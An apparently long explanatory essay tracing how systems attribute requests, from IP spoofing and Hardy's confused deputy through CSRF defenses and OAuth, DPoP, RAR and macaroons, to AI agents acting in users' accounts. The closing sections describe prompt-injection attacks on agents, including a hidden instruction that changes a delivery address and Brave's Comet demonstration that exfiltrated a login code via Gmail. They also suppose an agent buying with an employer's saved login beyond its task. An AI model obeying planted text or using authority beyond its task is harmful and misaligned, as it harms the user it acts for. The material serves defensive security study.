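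Luckie and colleagues recount that in April 2019 someone forged the addresses of large American banks to send suspicious scanning traffic. The addresses ended up on blocklists, and people whose security software relied on those lists could no longer reach their banks. Ferguson and Senie had warned of much the same trick in 1998.

Filters everywhere, fine enough to check each machine's address, would prevent both of these failures. They would not help with the following cases, in which every address is true:

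- *A botnet against a blocklist.* The victim would have to list hundreds of thousands of homes, and an attack of 35 seconds is over before a person could start. Blocking whole countries works badly too, because the devices in Qrator's botnet are spread across the United States, Brazil, India and elsewhere. Nor can a site easily block the companies whose machines send the most attack traffic. PC Gamer's *An unprecedented bombardment* (2026) reports that the largest sources in Cloudflare's data were cloud providers such as Microsoft, DigitalOcean and Oracle, which also host a great many legitimate businesses.
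- *A proxy against either list.* A site that trusts home addresses more than data-centre addresses will trust a proxy's customer. If the site blocks the home address, it shuts out the household, and the proxy's customer can move to another house.
- *A shared address against either list.* If 200 homes share an address and one of them has an infected television, a block on the address cuts off the other 199. An employer that allows the same address so that one employee can work from home admits 199 other households as well.
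- *An infected or borrowed machine against an allowlist.* Anything that runs on a listed computer gets in, whether or not its owner started it. Some AI companies publish the addresses their agents use, and a site that admits those addresses cannot tell from them which user an agent is working for.

Address lists still have uses. A company that requires a password for its database can sensibly also refuse connections from outside its own offices, because this greatly reduces the number of people who can try to guess the password. Automatic systems can also block the sources of a flood of traffic for a few minutes, accepting the loss of some real visitors to avoid losing all of them.

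Even with perfect filtering, Alice's shop could not tell from the source address whether she had made a request. A request from her home IP address would have come through her household's connection or her provider's shared address, but so would a stranger's request relayed by her television. A true source address shows where a packet entered the network, but not who decided to send it or whether they had permission.

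## Trusted programs that misuse valid authority, 1988 to 2020

Engineers call a program a *confused deputy* if someone else gets it to use its valid authority for a purpose that the authority's holder did not intend. This can happen even when the program is running on the right computer. The name comes from Hardy's short 1988 paper *The Confused Deputy*, which describes an incident about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that rented out computer time.

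### The compiler that overwrote the bills

Tymshare's customers could run a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the computer can execute. The compiler was in a directory called SYSX, along with STAT, a file that recorded which language features customers used, and BILL, which contained the company's billing information. The compiler had to update STAT, so Tymshare gave it a permission called a "home files license", which let it write to any file in its own directory.

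Customers could also name a file in which the compiler would put debugging output. The accident then took four steps:

1. A customer who had learned the billing file's name ran the compiler and gave (SYSX)BILL as the file for the debugging output.
2. The compiler asked the operating system to open (SYSX)BILL for writing.
3. The operating system checked whether the compiler could write in SYSX. The license said yes, so it opened the file.
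4. The compiler wrote the debugging output over the billing information.

Every permission check gave the correct result. The customer had the right to run the compiler and choose an output file, and the compiler had the right to write in SYSX. Nothing checked whether the customer had the right to write to BILL, because the request to open it came from the compiler.

Hardy considered several checks the compiler could make, but none worked. Refusing files in other directories would have removed a useful feature. Refusing everything in SYSX would have blocked people with legitimate access to that directory. The directory also had not yet been named SYSX when the programmers wrote the output code. Refusing only BILL would have left other sensitive files exposed. The output code had been correct until Tymshare granted the license for a different purpose.

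The compiler had authority from two sources, the customer and the license, and could not specify to the operating system which one it was using. Tymshare therefore added a command for "switching hats" that let a program choose between them. The request to open BILL would have failed under the customer's authority. But some programs soon needed more than two hats, and files were not the only things that needed protection. The last time Hardy wrote out the rule for opening a file, it contained fourteen "ands" and "ors".

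### Capabilities and the objections to them

Hardy's solution was the *capability*, a reference that both identifies something and authorizes its holder to use it. The compiler would hold a capability for STAT and use it to write statistics. A customer who wanted debugging output would give the compiler a capability for the output file instead of a name, and the compiler would use that capability to write the output. A customer who knew BILL's name but had no right to write to it would have no capability to give the compiler.

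Miller, Yee and Shapiro (2003), in *Capability Myths Demolished*, use the term *ambient authority* for authority that a program exercises without selecting it. They compare it to a door that opens automatically for anyone allowed through. Giving programs a separate key for each purpose would help, but not if a program tries every key until one works. A compiler that did this would still open the file BILL with its own key at a customer's request. A capability both identifies the file and grants the right to use it, so the program receives the two together.

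Capabilities did not replace permission lists in mainstream operating systems. One obstacle was that existing programs expect to open files by name, while in a pure capability system every program has to receive its authority from another program. Hardy's employer, Key Logic, had a pure capability system called KeyKOS. Hardy reported, without giving measurements, that the company's capability systems performed very well and were usually smaller than equivalent systems with permission lists. Hardy also warned that some systems had added capabilities to older permissions and ended up with the disadvantages of both.

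Critics argued that capabilities could not be contained. In 1984, Boebert described a program with low security clearance that writes one of its capabilities into shared memory. A program with high clearance reads the capability and can then use it to leak secrets to programs with lower clearance. Miller and colleagues replied that this works only if capabilities are passed as ordinary data. Most capability systems keep capabilities separate from data, and a program can pass a capability only to a program it already has a capability to reach. Miller later wrote on a web-standards mailing list that repeated citation of Boebert's claim was a crucial part of why academics dismissed capabilities.

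This reply is weaker on the web, where a capability is usually a string of characters, such as a secret link, and anyone who can send text can pass it on. Miller and colleagues accept that Boebert's result holds wherever a system cannot distinguish sending a capability from sending data.

Another objection was that nobody could take a capability back. Miller and colleagues answered with a method that Redell had described in 1974. The owner hands out a capability for a forwarder, a small program that passes requests on to the file. To end access, the owner switches the forwarder off.

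For attribution, the main objection to capabilities is that they work for whoever holds them, so a log of their use need not name anyone. A permission list at least ties each action to a user account. In a 2015 mailing-list exchange, Jerry Leichter complained that answering "who could have read the file?" in a capability system takes a lot of extra help. Frantz (2015), in *Do capabilities work?*, replied that capabilities can record the whole chain of responsibility if each recipient gets a new one tagged with that recipient's identity.

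Frantz was referring to Horton, a protocol that Miller, Donnelley and Karp had published in 2007 in *Delegating Responsibility in Digital Systems*. Suppose Alice can edit Carol's wiki page and wants Bob to edit it too. If Alice gives Bob her own capability, Carol will blame Alice for whatever Bob does. Under Horton, Alice asks Carol to make a new capability for Bob. Carol seals it so that only Bob can open it, which prevents Alice from using it to frame him. Carol can then log Bob's edits under his name and cut him off without affecting Alice.

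Horton answers the objection about missing names, but its log would still blame Bob if an outsider tricked his software into vandalizing the page.

### Cross-site request forgery

Web browsers have the same problem as Tymshare's compiler. Waterken's *The Confused Deputy rides again!* points out that a browser holds its user's passwords and cookies and acts for both the user and every website whose pages it displays. An ordinary request does not indicate whether it was made for the user or for one of those websites. Miller lists an August 2000 post by Kragen Sitaker among the earliest diagnoses of confused deputies on the web.

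The best-known attack of this kind is *cross-site request forgery*, or CSRF, in which one site's page makes a visitor's browser send an unwanted request to another site. Zeller and Felten (2008), in *Cross-Site Request Forgeries*, explain how it works. Against Alice's shop, it would go like this:

1. Alice logs in to the shop, which gives her browser a session cookie.
2. Without logging out, she opens a hostile page in another tab.
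3. The page contains an invisible form, already filled in with an order for a laptop and the attacker's address, and a script that submits the form to the shop.
4. Alice's browser sends the order and attaches her cookie, because the request is going to the shop.
5. The shop finds her session and accepts the order.

The attacker never sees the cookie. The browser's *same-origin policy* stops a page from reading another site's data, including the shop's reply, but doesn't stop it from sending the request. In 1985, Morris described an impostor in much the same position, who could not see the replies to forged packets but could predict what to send next.

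Zeller and Felten showed that a blind attack of this kind could steal money from customers of ING Direct, then the fourth-largest savings bank in the United States. A hostile page could open a checking account in the victim's name, move savings into it, add the attacker as a payee and send the money. Each step was a request the attacker could write in advance. The bank's encryption did not prevent this, because the victim's browser encrypted the forged requests too.

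Zeller and Felten looked at about ten popular sites and found four with serious vulnerabilities. *Defeating Cross-Site Request Forgery Attacks with Browser-Enforced Authenticity Protection* reports that one of its authors checked about a dozen sites he used and also found four. These samples are too small to give a rate for the whole web, but they suggest that such flaws were easy to find. On a credit union's site, his test attacks moved one cent between accounts and registered an outside account. A thief could have combined the two to steal money if the credit union had not required customers to contact its help desk before it would accept a new outside account.

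The checks that identify a sender all pass in a CSRF attack. The source address is Alice's own, so an ingress filter forwards the packets and the handshake completes. The User-Agent string correctly describes her browser. The cookie is the one the shop gave her. A password or certificate stored in the browser would not stop the attack either, because the browser attaches those automatically too.

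A site that trusts certain addresses is especially exposed. *RequestRodeo* (Johns and Winter, 2006) describes company servers that accept requests from any browser behind the firewall. An outsider cannot reach such a server directly, but a hostile page open in an employee's browser can send it requests. In Mexico, attackers exploited home routers without having to forge a packet. They sent people an email containing an image tag whose address was a command to the recipient's router. When someone viewed the email, the router changed its record of where to find a leading Mexican bank, and later visits to the bank went to the attackers' server.

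*ACLs don't* (Close, 2009) attributes such failures to information that permission lists lose when more than two parties are involved. The hostile page causes the browser to send an order to the shop, but the browser's request identifies Alice and not the page.

### Restoring the missing information

The most popular defense in 2008 was a secret token. When the shop sends Alice its checkout page, it puts an unguessable value in a hidden field of the order form. Her browser returns the value with the order, and the shop rejects any order without it. A hostile page can submit a form to the shop but cannot read the shop's pages, so it would have to guess the value. The token therefore adds evidence that the order came from a form the shop gave Alice. Waterken's essay describes this as a move from ambient to explicit authority, so the token is a limited form of Hardy's solution.

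The shop must also tie the token to Alice's session, or an attacker could use a token from another account. One method is to compute

```
token = HMAC(shop's secret key, Alice's session identifier)
```

HMAC is a function that turns a key and a message into a code that nobody can compute without the key. The shop recomputes the code when the order arrives, so it doesn't need to store the tokens. Someone who learns the token cannot recover the session identifier from it.

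*Robust Defenses for Cross-Site Request Forgery* (Barth, Jackson and Mitchell, 2008) recommended this design for some sites but found that developers often implemented tokens incorrectly. NoForge, a tool that added tokens to pages automatically, also added them to links to other sites, which revealed the tokens to those sites. Many sites had no token on the login form because a visitor has no session before logging in. An attacker could therefore log Alice in under the attacker's account. At a search engine, her searches would then appear in the attacker's search history, so the service would attribute her actions to the attacker.

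A site could instead check the Referer header, which gives the address of the page that started a request. The shop would accept orders only from its own pages. But some legitimate requests arrive without the header. Rejecting them turns away real customers, while accepting them lets an attacker get around the check by making the browser leave the header out. Facebook's login form had this weakness.

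Barth and colleagues measured how many customers that would be. In April 2008 they spent $100 on each of two advertising networks and bought 283,945 displays of an advertisement, which reached 163,767 different network addresses over four days. Each display made the browser send a series of requests, with and without encryption, to two servers with different domain names, and the servers recorded which headers arrived. No one had to click on the advertisement, which also shows how freely a page can send requests from a visitor's browser.

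The Referer header was missing or wrong for roughly 3% to 11% of users over unencrypted connections, but only 0.05% to 0.22% over encrypted ones. A site that required a correct header would have turned those users away. Barth later said that people who ran large websites had called a loss of even 3% unacceptable.

The difference also suggests that equipment on the network was removing the header, since such equipment can edit unencrypted requests but normally cannot edit encrypted ones. Scripts in the advertisement could often read the referring address inside the browser when the server had not received it, which is further evidence of removal on the network. The likely motive was privacy, since the header can reveal a person's search terms or the address of a confidential company page.

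Barth and colleagues therefore proposed a new header, Origin, which names the site that started the request but not the particular page. In the same experiment, a test version was missing from only 0.029% to 0.047% of unencrypted form submissions. Those rates may have been optimistic, because nobody yet had a reason to remove a header that was not in use. Browsers later adopted Origin. Under the original proposal, browsers would send it only with POST requests, which forms normally use to change something. Sites therefore also had to refuse to change anything in response to GET requests, which links and images use.

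Tokens and headers protect only the sites that check them. *SameSite*, a label that a site can put on a cookie, moves the check into the browser, which then leaves the cookie out of requests that other sites start. In 2006, Johns and Winter had tried a similar approach with a program that removed cookies from all such requests, but it broke legitimate features, such as buttons for sharing a video on Facebook. SameSite lets each site choose how strict the browser should be. Under the "Strict" setting, the browser never sends the cookie with a request that another site starts. Under "Lax", it makes an exception for ordinary links, so Alice is still logged in when she follows a link to the shop from an email. In 2020, Google's Chrome began treating unlabeled cookies as Lax, and other browsers built on its engine followed, which protected many sites whose developers had done nothing about CSRF.

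SameSite also stops some attacks that get past the other defenses. In *clickjacking*, a hostile page loads the shop's real page in an invisible frame on top of a game. Alice thinks she is clicking on the game but presses the shop's order button. The form has the right token and the Origin header names the shop, because the order started on the shop's page. If the shop's cookie is marked Lax, the browser loads the frame without it, and the shop shows a logged-out page. Waterken's essay describes a simpler trick that Lax doesn't prevent. The hostile page sends the whole browser to the shop just as Alice is about to click, and the browser includes the cookie with that visit.

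| Order that reaches the shop | Source address and ordinary cookie | Secret token | Origin header | Lax cookie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice orders on the shop's page | passes | passes | passes | passes |
| A hostile page submits a hidden form | passes | blocked | blocked | blocked |
| Alice clicks a shop button in an invisible frame | passes | passes | passes | blocked |
| A hostile page switches to the shop just before Alice clicks | passes | passes | passes | passes |

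### When the instruction is a sentence

These defenses worked because the browser kept track of which site each page came from and the pages could not change that record. The browser reports the site in the Origin header and uses the same record to decide whether to send a SameSite cookie. The secret token works only if the browser stops one site from reading another's pages.

Like the first router in Ferguson and Senie's scheme, the browser has the information needed for the check. Adding a check to browsers was also much easier than deploying source address validation, which needs tens of thousands of networks to act. A few companies make the major browsers, and a change to one protects all its users.

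The browser records which site sent a request, but not what the user wanted. That record was enough to stop ordinary CSRF, where the unwanted request comes from another site. It doesn't help when the legitimate site sends a request the user didn't want, as in the last row of the table.

An AI agent can make the same mistake without anyone tricking Alice into a click. Suppose her agent is reading reviews on the shop's own site, and one review says that all orders must now go to a different address. This is *prompt injection*, in which someone places text in material an agent reads and the agent treats it as an instruction. If the agent obeys, it fills in and submits the shop's own form, so the token is correct, the Origin header names the shop, and the browser sends the cookie. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) applies Hardy's term to agents tricked by malicious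 content into misusing valid credentials.

Barth and colleagues considered an attacker who could post content on the trusted site itself, such as an image in a forum. That attacker could trigger only GET requests, so a site was safe if it never changed anything in response to one. But a sentence in a review may lead the agent to do anything it can do.

An equivalent of the Origin header would have to show whose words led to the order, Alice's or the reviewer's. The software that runs the agent can record where each piece of text came from. Connecting a piece of text to an action is difficult, because the model reads Alice's request and the review together and either may influence what it does next. Asking the model for its reasons is not dependable, since Tomašev and colleagues warn that a model's written reasoning does not always match its internal state.

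The agent also cannot ignore everything on the page, because it needs the product's name and price to place the order. Hardy's cure still helps, even if nobody can tell which sentence the agent followed. If the agent has authority only to order paper for Alice's saved address, the review cannot make it send anything elsewhere.

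## From shared passwords to limited tokens, 2007 to 2023

If Alice wants her agent to be able to order paper and nothing else, the shop must be able to issue a credential that grants less than full access to her account. For years, most websites could not do this. To act for a user, a program logged in with the user's password, and the website treated it as the user.

*The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, 2012) lists the problems with sharing passwords. Suppose a woman gives a photo-printing website the password to her photo-sharing account. The printing site has to keep the password for later visits, typically as readable text. It can reach everything in the account, because she can't limit its access to certain pictures or to one week. To stop it, she has to change her password, which also cuts off every other application she gave it to. Anyone who breaks into one of those applications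 gets the password and all the data it protects.

OAuth gives an application a token instead of the user's password. A small group of developers published the first version in 2007. The IETF published OAuth 2.0, an incompatible redesign, in October 2012.

### How an application gets a token

OAuth 2.0 involves a user, an application, an authorization server that handles logins and approvals, and the service that holds the user's data. One company can run both the authorization server and the service, as Alice's shop would. The application here is the software that runs her agent. Its developer has registered it with the shop and received an identifier and a secret.

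Hardt describes several ways to get a token. The main one, the authorization-code flow, works like this:

1. The application sends Alice's browser to the authorization server with the application's identifier, the access it wants, a return address and a random value called `state`. The authorization server learns which application is asking, and for what.
2. The authorization server asks Alice to log in and approve the request. Alice learns what access the application wants, and the authorization server learns whether she agrees. The application never sees her password.
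3. The authorization server sends her browser back to the return address with a short-lived code and the same `state` value. The application learns that she agreed.
4. The application sends the code straight to the authorization server, together with its own identifier and secret. The authorization server learns that the application Alice approved is the one using the code, and returns an access token.
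5. The application sends the token with each request to the service. The service learns whose account the token is for, what it permits and whether it is still valid.

The authorization server sends a code instead of a token in step 3 because that step passes through Alice's browser, where other software might read it. A thief who copies the code can't exchange it for a token without the application's secret. Hardt recommends that codes last at most ten minutes, and the authorization server must refuse a code that has already been used. The `state` value protects against cross-site request forgery because the application can reject a code that arrives without the value it sent.

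People who take apart an application on Alice's laptop can find any secret built into it. The application can instead use an extension called PKCE, which creates a new secret for each login, sends only a hash of it in step 1 and sends the secret itself in step 4. GitHub (2025) offers this kind of login to coding programs that connect to its tools for agents.

The access token in Hardt's example lasts an hour. The application may also receive a refresh token, which it can exchange for new access tokens without asking Alice again. She can withdraw this application's access without changing her password.

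OAuth therefore fixes much of what was wrong with shared passwords, but it helps only a little with attribution. The service can find out which application holds the token if the authorization server passes that information on, but OAuth 2.0 leaves the server and the service to arrange this themselves. A 2020 extension called token exchange can also identify both the user and the agent in a token. But Alice takes part only in step 2, so the shop cannot tell whether she asked for a particular order the following week. Even her approval is uncertain if the agent controls her logged-in browser, because the agent could press the approval button itself.

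### Scopes and one very broad example

In step 1 the application uses *scopes*, labels for classes of operations, to describe the access it wants. OAuth 2.0 defines only their format, a space-separated list of words. Each authorization server decides which words exist and what they permit.

GitHub, where programmers keep code in projects called repositories, publishes its whole list. These entries come from GitHub's *Scopes for OAuth apps*:

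| Scope | What it permits |
|---|---|
| (none) | Reading public information |
| `user:email` | Reading the user's email addresses |
| `repo:status` | Reading and changing the status marks on versions of code, without access to the code |
| `public_repo` | Reading and changing code in public repositories, and some related records |
| `repo` | Reading and changing code in public and private repositories, and managing collaborators, invitations, projects and an organization's team memberships |
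| `delete_repo` | Deleting repositories that the user administers |

Some of these scopes are narrow, but none lets an application read private code without also being able to change it. GitHub's *Authorizing OAuth apps* confirms this and explains that applications request repository access for the whole account. An application that needs to read one file in one private repository therefore has to ask for `repo`. A scope never gives an application more authority than the user has, but this limit does little to protect a user who has a lot of authority.

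*Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) describes a user who connects a coding agent to GitHub's MCP server, a program that offers GitHub's operations to agents as tools. The user logs in with a classic personal access token, which is created on GitHub's settings page and uses the same scopes as OAuth applications. With the `repo` scope, the token gives the agent about 40 tools, including 16 for writing, and they work in any repository open to the user.

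The user then asks for a summary of the open issues, or reported problems, in one repository, which requires two read-only tools. If the user has 50 repositories and every tool works on each of them, the token allows about 2,000 combinations of tool and repository, but the task needs only two. Parkinson and colleagues cite a reported attack that exploited such unneeded access, in which an instruction planted in a public repository led an agent to read its user's private repositories and publish them.

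Users who follow the instructions can easily end up with this token. In its guide to the server, GitHub advises them to grant minimum scopes, and the first one it lists is `repo`. GitHub (2026) has since made the server hide any tool that a classic token's scopes do not permit. This prevents failed calls, but a token with `repo` still allows the use of all 16 writing tools.

GitHub (2022) introduced fine-grained personal access tokens, which can be limited to chosen repositories and to read-only access. Parkinson and colleagues conclude that a token with read access to the one repository would have prevented the attack. But GitHub's *Managing your personal access tokens* still lists things that only classic tokens can do, such as contributing to a public repository where the user is not a member or working with several organizations at once.

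The larger difficulty is that an agent's next task may need different access. After the summary, the user may want the agent to fix a failing build, which requires permission to change code, and the task after that may involve another repository. The user can make a new token each time or make one broad token and forget about it. People seem to prefer the broad token, or at least end up with it. Parkinson and colleagues cite a study of 447,000 automated GitHub workflows, which found that 99.8% had more privileges than they needed.

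### Tying a token to its holder

Most OAuth tokens are bearer tokens, so a service accepts them from anyone who has a copy. In *OAuth 2.0 Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP)*, Fett, Campbell and colleagues (2023) mention leaks through software flaws such as Heartbleed, which exposed the memory of servers, and a theft of GitHub tokens. A hostile or hacked service that receives a token can also present it to other services that accept it and pose as the application.

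Short lifetimes limit how long a thief can use a token. A *sender-constrained* token offers stronger protection because it works only for an application that can prove it holds a particular private key. The application keeps the key secret and proves it has it by making signatures that anyone with the matching public key can check.

*OAuth 2.0 Mutual-TLS Client Authentication and Certificate-Bound Access Tokens* (Campbell, Bradley and colleagues, 2020) describes one method, which uses TLS, the protocol that encrypts web traffic. Normally only the server presents a certificate when a TLS connection opens. In mutual TLS, the application also presents one and proves that it holds the private key. The authorization server ties the token to that certificate, and the service rejects the token if it arrives over a connection that uses a different certificate. But browsers handle such certificates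 awkwardly, which is one reason Fett and colleagues designed DPoP to work without them.

Under DPoP, the application creates its own pair of keys and sends the public one when it asks for a token. The authorization server ties the token to that key. With every later request, the application sends a newly signed proof that contains:

- the type of request, such as POST
- the address of the request, such as the shop's order page
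- the time
- an identifier that the application has not used before
- a hash of the access token

The service checks the proof's signature against the key tied to the token, then checks that the rest of the proof matches the request. A thief who has only the token cannot make a valid proof. If the thief has also recorded an old proof, they can reuse it only for the same type of request to the same address, and only for the seconds or minutes that the service accepts it. The service can block this reuse too by storing the identifiers of recent proofs and rejecting repeats.

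A proof can still mislead a service about where a request came from. Fett and colleagues describe a bank employee who prepares proofs with future timestamps on a bank computer, copies them to another machine and uses them there, out of reach of the bank's audit controls. To prevent this, the service can require each proof to include a recent, unpredictable value chosen by the service.

Malicious code that runs inside the application is a harder problem. If the key is in secure hardware, the code may be unable to copy it, but it can still have the application sign anything. Fett and colleagues think there is most likely no feasible defense at this level except keeping such code out.

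An agent that follows a planted instruction, such as the one in the shop's review, causes the same problem without any malicious code. The agent's own software makes the request, signs the proof with the right key and sends the right token. Binding a token to a client, which keeps a thief from using it, therefore doesn't prevent the wrong request from going through.

The proof does not cover the contents of the order, so a proof for $32 of paper would also fit an order for $400 of paper. TLS already keeps outsiders from changing the order in transit. Signing the contents would give the shop better evidence of what the agent's software sent, but the software would also sign a mistaken order.

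### Permission for one order

To refuse the $400 order, the shop needs to know what Alice allowed. A scope such as `place_orders` cannot express her $40 limit. Lodderstedt, Richer and Campbell, in *OAuth 2.0 Rich Authorization Requests*, make the same complaint about bank transfers, where a scope can permit payments in general but cannot express "45 Euros to Merchant A". Their 2023 standard, known as RAR, lets an application describe the permission it wants in a structured form. For the printer paper, the request might contain:

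```
{
  "type": "shop_order",
  "actions": ["place"],
  "item": "printer-paper",
  "maximum_total": { "currency": "USD", "amount": "40.00" },
  "ship_to": "saved-address",
  "maximum_orders": 1
}
```

The standard requires only the `type` field and suggests a few others, including `actions`. The shop would have to define the rest. When the application sends this request, the authorization server shows Alice the details for her approval. If she approves, it issues a token and makes the approved details available to the order service, either inside the token or when the service queries the server about the token.

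The order service compares each order with those details. It accepts an order for $32 of paper sent to the saved address, but refuses $400 of paper, a laptop or delivery to a different address, whatever led the agent to request it. The last field limits the number of orders, so the shop has to count those made with the token. Without that field, the agent could place the $32 order a hundred times, because each order would be under the spending limit.

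RAR also lets the shop record what Alice approved as well as what the agent did. But the agent's software writes the request, so if the agent misread $40 as $400, the request would contain the wrong figure, and Alice would have to notice it on the approval page. She would also have to approve a new request for each new kind of purchase, and people who see many such pages may stop reading them.

Comparing two permissions can also be difficult. If an application already has "write" access and asks for "read", the authorization server has to know whether writing includes reading at that service. Lodderstedt and colleagues provide no general method for this, because the meaning of the fields differs between services.

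This variety is a particular problem for an agent that may visit any shop. Zehavi (2026), in *OAuth 2.0 RAR Metadata and Error Signaling*, notes that RAR has no standard way for a service to describe the fields it accepts, so applications rely on separate agreements. A bank can make such agreements with its regular partners, but Alice's agent would have to know each shop's format in advance. Zehavi has proposed a standard description that applications could look up, but the proposal was still a draft in June 2026.

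### Restrictions that the holder can add

With RAR, the authorization server must issue a new token whenever someone wants a narrower one. *Macaroons* (Birgisson, Politz and colleagues, 2014) introduces a credential that its holder can narrow without contacting anyone. The name is a play on cookies, which the paper describes as easy to steal, broad in authority and inflexible.

A macaroon consists of an identifier, a list of restrictions called *caveats*, and a signature. The signature comes from HMAC, the keyed function that some sites also use to make their tokens against cross-site request forgery. Suppose the shop gives Alice's software a macaroon for placing orders, and the software adds two caveats before passing it to the agent:

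```
s0 = HMAC(shop's secret key, "orders for Alice, no. 7731")
s1 = HMAC(s0, "total at most $40")
s2 = HMAC(s1, "ship to saved address")
```

The shop computes `s0` and sends it with the identifier. Alice's software uses `s0` as the key for the first caveat, and the result, `s1`, as the key for the second. The agent receives the identifier, both caveats and the last signature, `s2`, but not `s0` or `s1`.

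When an order arrives, the shop starts from its secret key and repeats the chain through every caveat on the list. If the result matches the signature, nobody has altered the list. The shop then checks that the order meets every caveat.

The agent can restrict the macaroon further, for instance before giving it to a second agent that does the actual buying. It computes

```
s3 = HMAC(s2, "printer paper only")
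```

and passes on `s3` in place of `s2`. It needs no secret from the shop to do this.

The agent cannot remove a caveat, however. If it deletes "ship to saved address" from the list, the shop's calculation ends at `s1`, so the agent would have to supply `s1` as the signature. It has only `s2`, and nobody can feasibly work backwards through HMAC to find the key that produced it. Nor can the agent rewrite the $40 limit, because it would need `s0`, which it can't feasibly recover either.

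The limits hold only if Alice's software gives the agent the narrower macaroon, with `s2`, and withholds the original, with `s0`. An agent that also has the original can ignore the narrower version. The software can hand over the narrower macaroon before the agent reads any reviews, so nothing in a review can enable the agent to exceed the limits.

Macaroons share some weaknesses with the other tokens. The shop has to understand each caveat, so there still has to be an agreed way to write "total at most $40". Anyone who holds a plain macaroon can use it, and the chain does not record who added which caveat. Madden (2024), in a presentation on macaroons, shows that a caveat can protect against theft by carrying the standard OAuth field that ties a token to a key. Other caveats can carry OAuth's scopes and expiry times, so a service can combine the two systems.

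Birgisson and colleagues designed macaroons to be simple and efficient enough for services to adopt, because they thought earlier flexible credentials were not. Ten years later, Madden still listed reasons not to use macaroons, including the lack of a standard and a main software library that few people liked. But his reading list includes an article and code from Fly.io, a hosting company that has built its own version.

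Neither RAR nor macaroons appears to be commonly used to limit agents in 2026. In their November survey, *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, Zhou and Zhang (2026) mention a research system, CAPMAS, that chooses scopes to suit a task and puts them in macaroons. But they describe the scopes in the emerging industry standards, MCP and the Agent2Agent protocol for communication between agents, as coarse-grained. An agent that relies on those standards alone probably holds a token that permits a whole class of operations, so a limit such as Alice's $40 has to come from a separate check on what the agent does.

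## AI agents acting inside the user's account, 2023 to 2026

In 2022 a chatbot could recommend a brand of printer paper, but the user had to order it. Over the next three years, AI companies connected their models to mailboxes, code repositories and browsers, using credentials that users supplied.

### From advice to action

OpenAI introduced plugins for ChatGPT in March 2023 and a more general version for developers, function calling, that June. In both, the model receives descriptions of *tools*, which are programs for tasks such as searching a mailbox or placing an order. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* describes a cycle in which the model writes a structured call, the surrounding software carries it out, and the result goes back to the model, where it can influence the next call. The surrounding software can attach the user's credential, as a browser attaches a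 cookie.

In November 2024, Anthropic published the Model Context Protocol, which standardizes how AI applications connect to external tools and data. One review cites a study of public repositories that found 177,436 agent tools created between that month and February 2026. A growing share of them took actions.

Coding agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code (February 2025) and OpenAI's Codex CLI (April 2025) run commands on the developer's own computer, so they can often use any key the developer has left there. These keys can also leak without any decision by the model. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (Rashidi, 2026) lists a flaw in Claude Code that let a malicious repository extract a developer's Anthropic keys before the developer had confirmed that they trusted the repository. Version 2.0.65 fixed the flaw.

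Browser agents can use accounts on services that have no programming interface. Anthropic's "computer use" feature (October 2024) let Claude operate a screen, mouse and keyboard, and OpenAI's Operator (January 2025) ran a browser on OpenAI's servers. Perplexity's Comet (July 2025) and OpenAI's Atlas (October 2025) put the agent inside a browser on the user's computer, where it could access the accounts the user had logged in to.

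By late 2026 agents were doing much longer jobs. In *FrontierBreach*, a benchmark from the security company PromptArmor, agents analyze a bond portfolio and recommend a trading strategy. Agents had also become good at finding security flaws. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), Anthropic's Mythos 5.2 rediscovered 89.6% of 1,829 published software vulnerabilities.

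### Three ways to get an unwanted order

Suppose Alice's agent is buying the paper in her logged-in browser. An outsider could hijack the agent through prompt injection, making it follow their instructions with Alice's authority and place an order she doesn't want.

The agent could also misunderstand her. If she asks for paper to be sent "to the office" and her account lists two offices, the agent might pick the one she left last year.

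The agent could also use more authority than the task needs. If the checkout page returns a temporary error, the agent might find a saved login for Alice's employer's account and buy the paper there. The paper, price and delivery address would all be correct, and Alice may not notice that anything went wrong. Zhou and Zhang point out that completing a task does not prove that an agent stayed within the authority its user gave it.

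These three problems need different remedies. A clearer instruction from Alice might prevent the misunderstanding but would do little to stop a hostile web page. Removing the employer's login from her computer would prevent the purchase on the wrong account, but not a delivery to the wrong office.

### A product page that changes the address

A product description can redirect an order just as the planted review could. Suppose an outside seller hides an instruction for AI assistants to replace the delivery address, using white text on a white background. Alice would not see it, but her agent reads the page's code, changes the address and buys the $32 paper.

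The order then goes through every source-based control described so far:

| Control | What it finds | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Ingress filter | The packets carry the address of Alice's own connection | passes |
| TCP handshake | Her computer receives the shop's replies | passes |
| Address allowlist or blocklist | The order comes from her usual home address | passes |
| User-Agent string | It describes her usual browser | passes |
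| Session cookie | It is the one the shop gave her | passes |
| Secret form token, Origin header, SameSite cookie | The order started on the shop's own page | passes |
| Token tied to a key, if the agent uses the shop's programming interface instead | The agent's own software signed the request | passes |

If the agent ran on a provider's servers, the shop could refuse the order because it came from a data-centre IP address, but it would then refuse the correct order too. Even a rule that orders ship only to a saved address fails if the agent can edit that address first, as it probably can in a logged-in browser.

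### Two demonstrations of hijacking

Researchers at Brave, which makes a competing browser, demonstrated a similar attack on Comet in the summer of 2025. Chaikin and Sahib, in *Agentic Browser Security*, describe a Reddit comment with instructions behind a spoiler tag, which hides text until a reader clicks on it. The user had only to open the page and click Comet's button for a summary. The agent then took these steps:

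1. It opened the user's Perplexity account page and read the email address there.
2. It started a new login to Perplexity with that address, which made the company email a one-time code.
3. It opened Gmail, where the user was already logged in, and read the code.
4. It posted the email address and the code as a reply to the Reddit comment.

The attacker could then use both to take over the Perplexity account. The browser's same-origin policy did not prevent this, because the Reddit page never read Gmail. The agent read both sites and carried information between them.

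Brave reported the flaw on July 25, 2025. Perplexity acknowledged it and released a fix two days later, but the fix was incomplete. The flaw appeared to be fixed on August 13, and Brave published its findings a week later. Further tests then showed that Perplexity still had not fully fixed it. Chaikin and Sahib showed that the attack worked but reported no victims, so their findings are not evidence that criminals were using it.

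*Prompt injections in agentic browsers*, a later post about Brave's work, says that several more disclosures showed Comet was not a one-off case. In October 2025 Willison quoted part of a hijacked agent's action log from one of these disclosures, including the entry "Opening Gmail to check recent email". The entry is accurate, but an agent could have produced the same one if its user had asked it to check their email, so a reader could not tell from it that the request came from a stranger.

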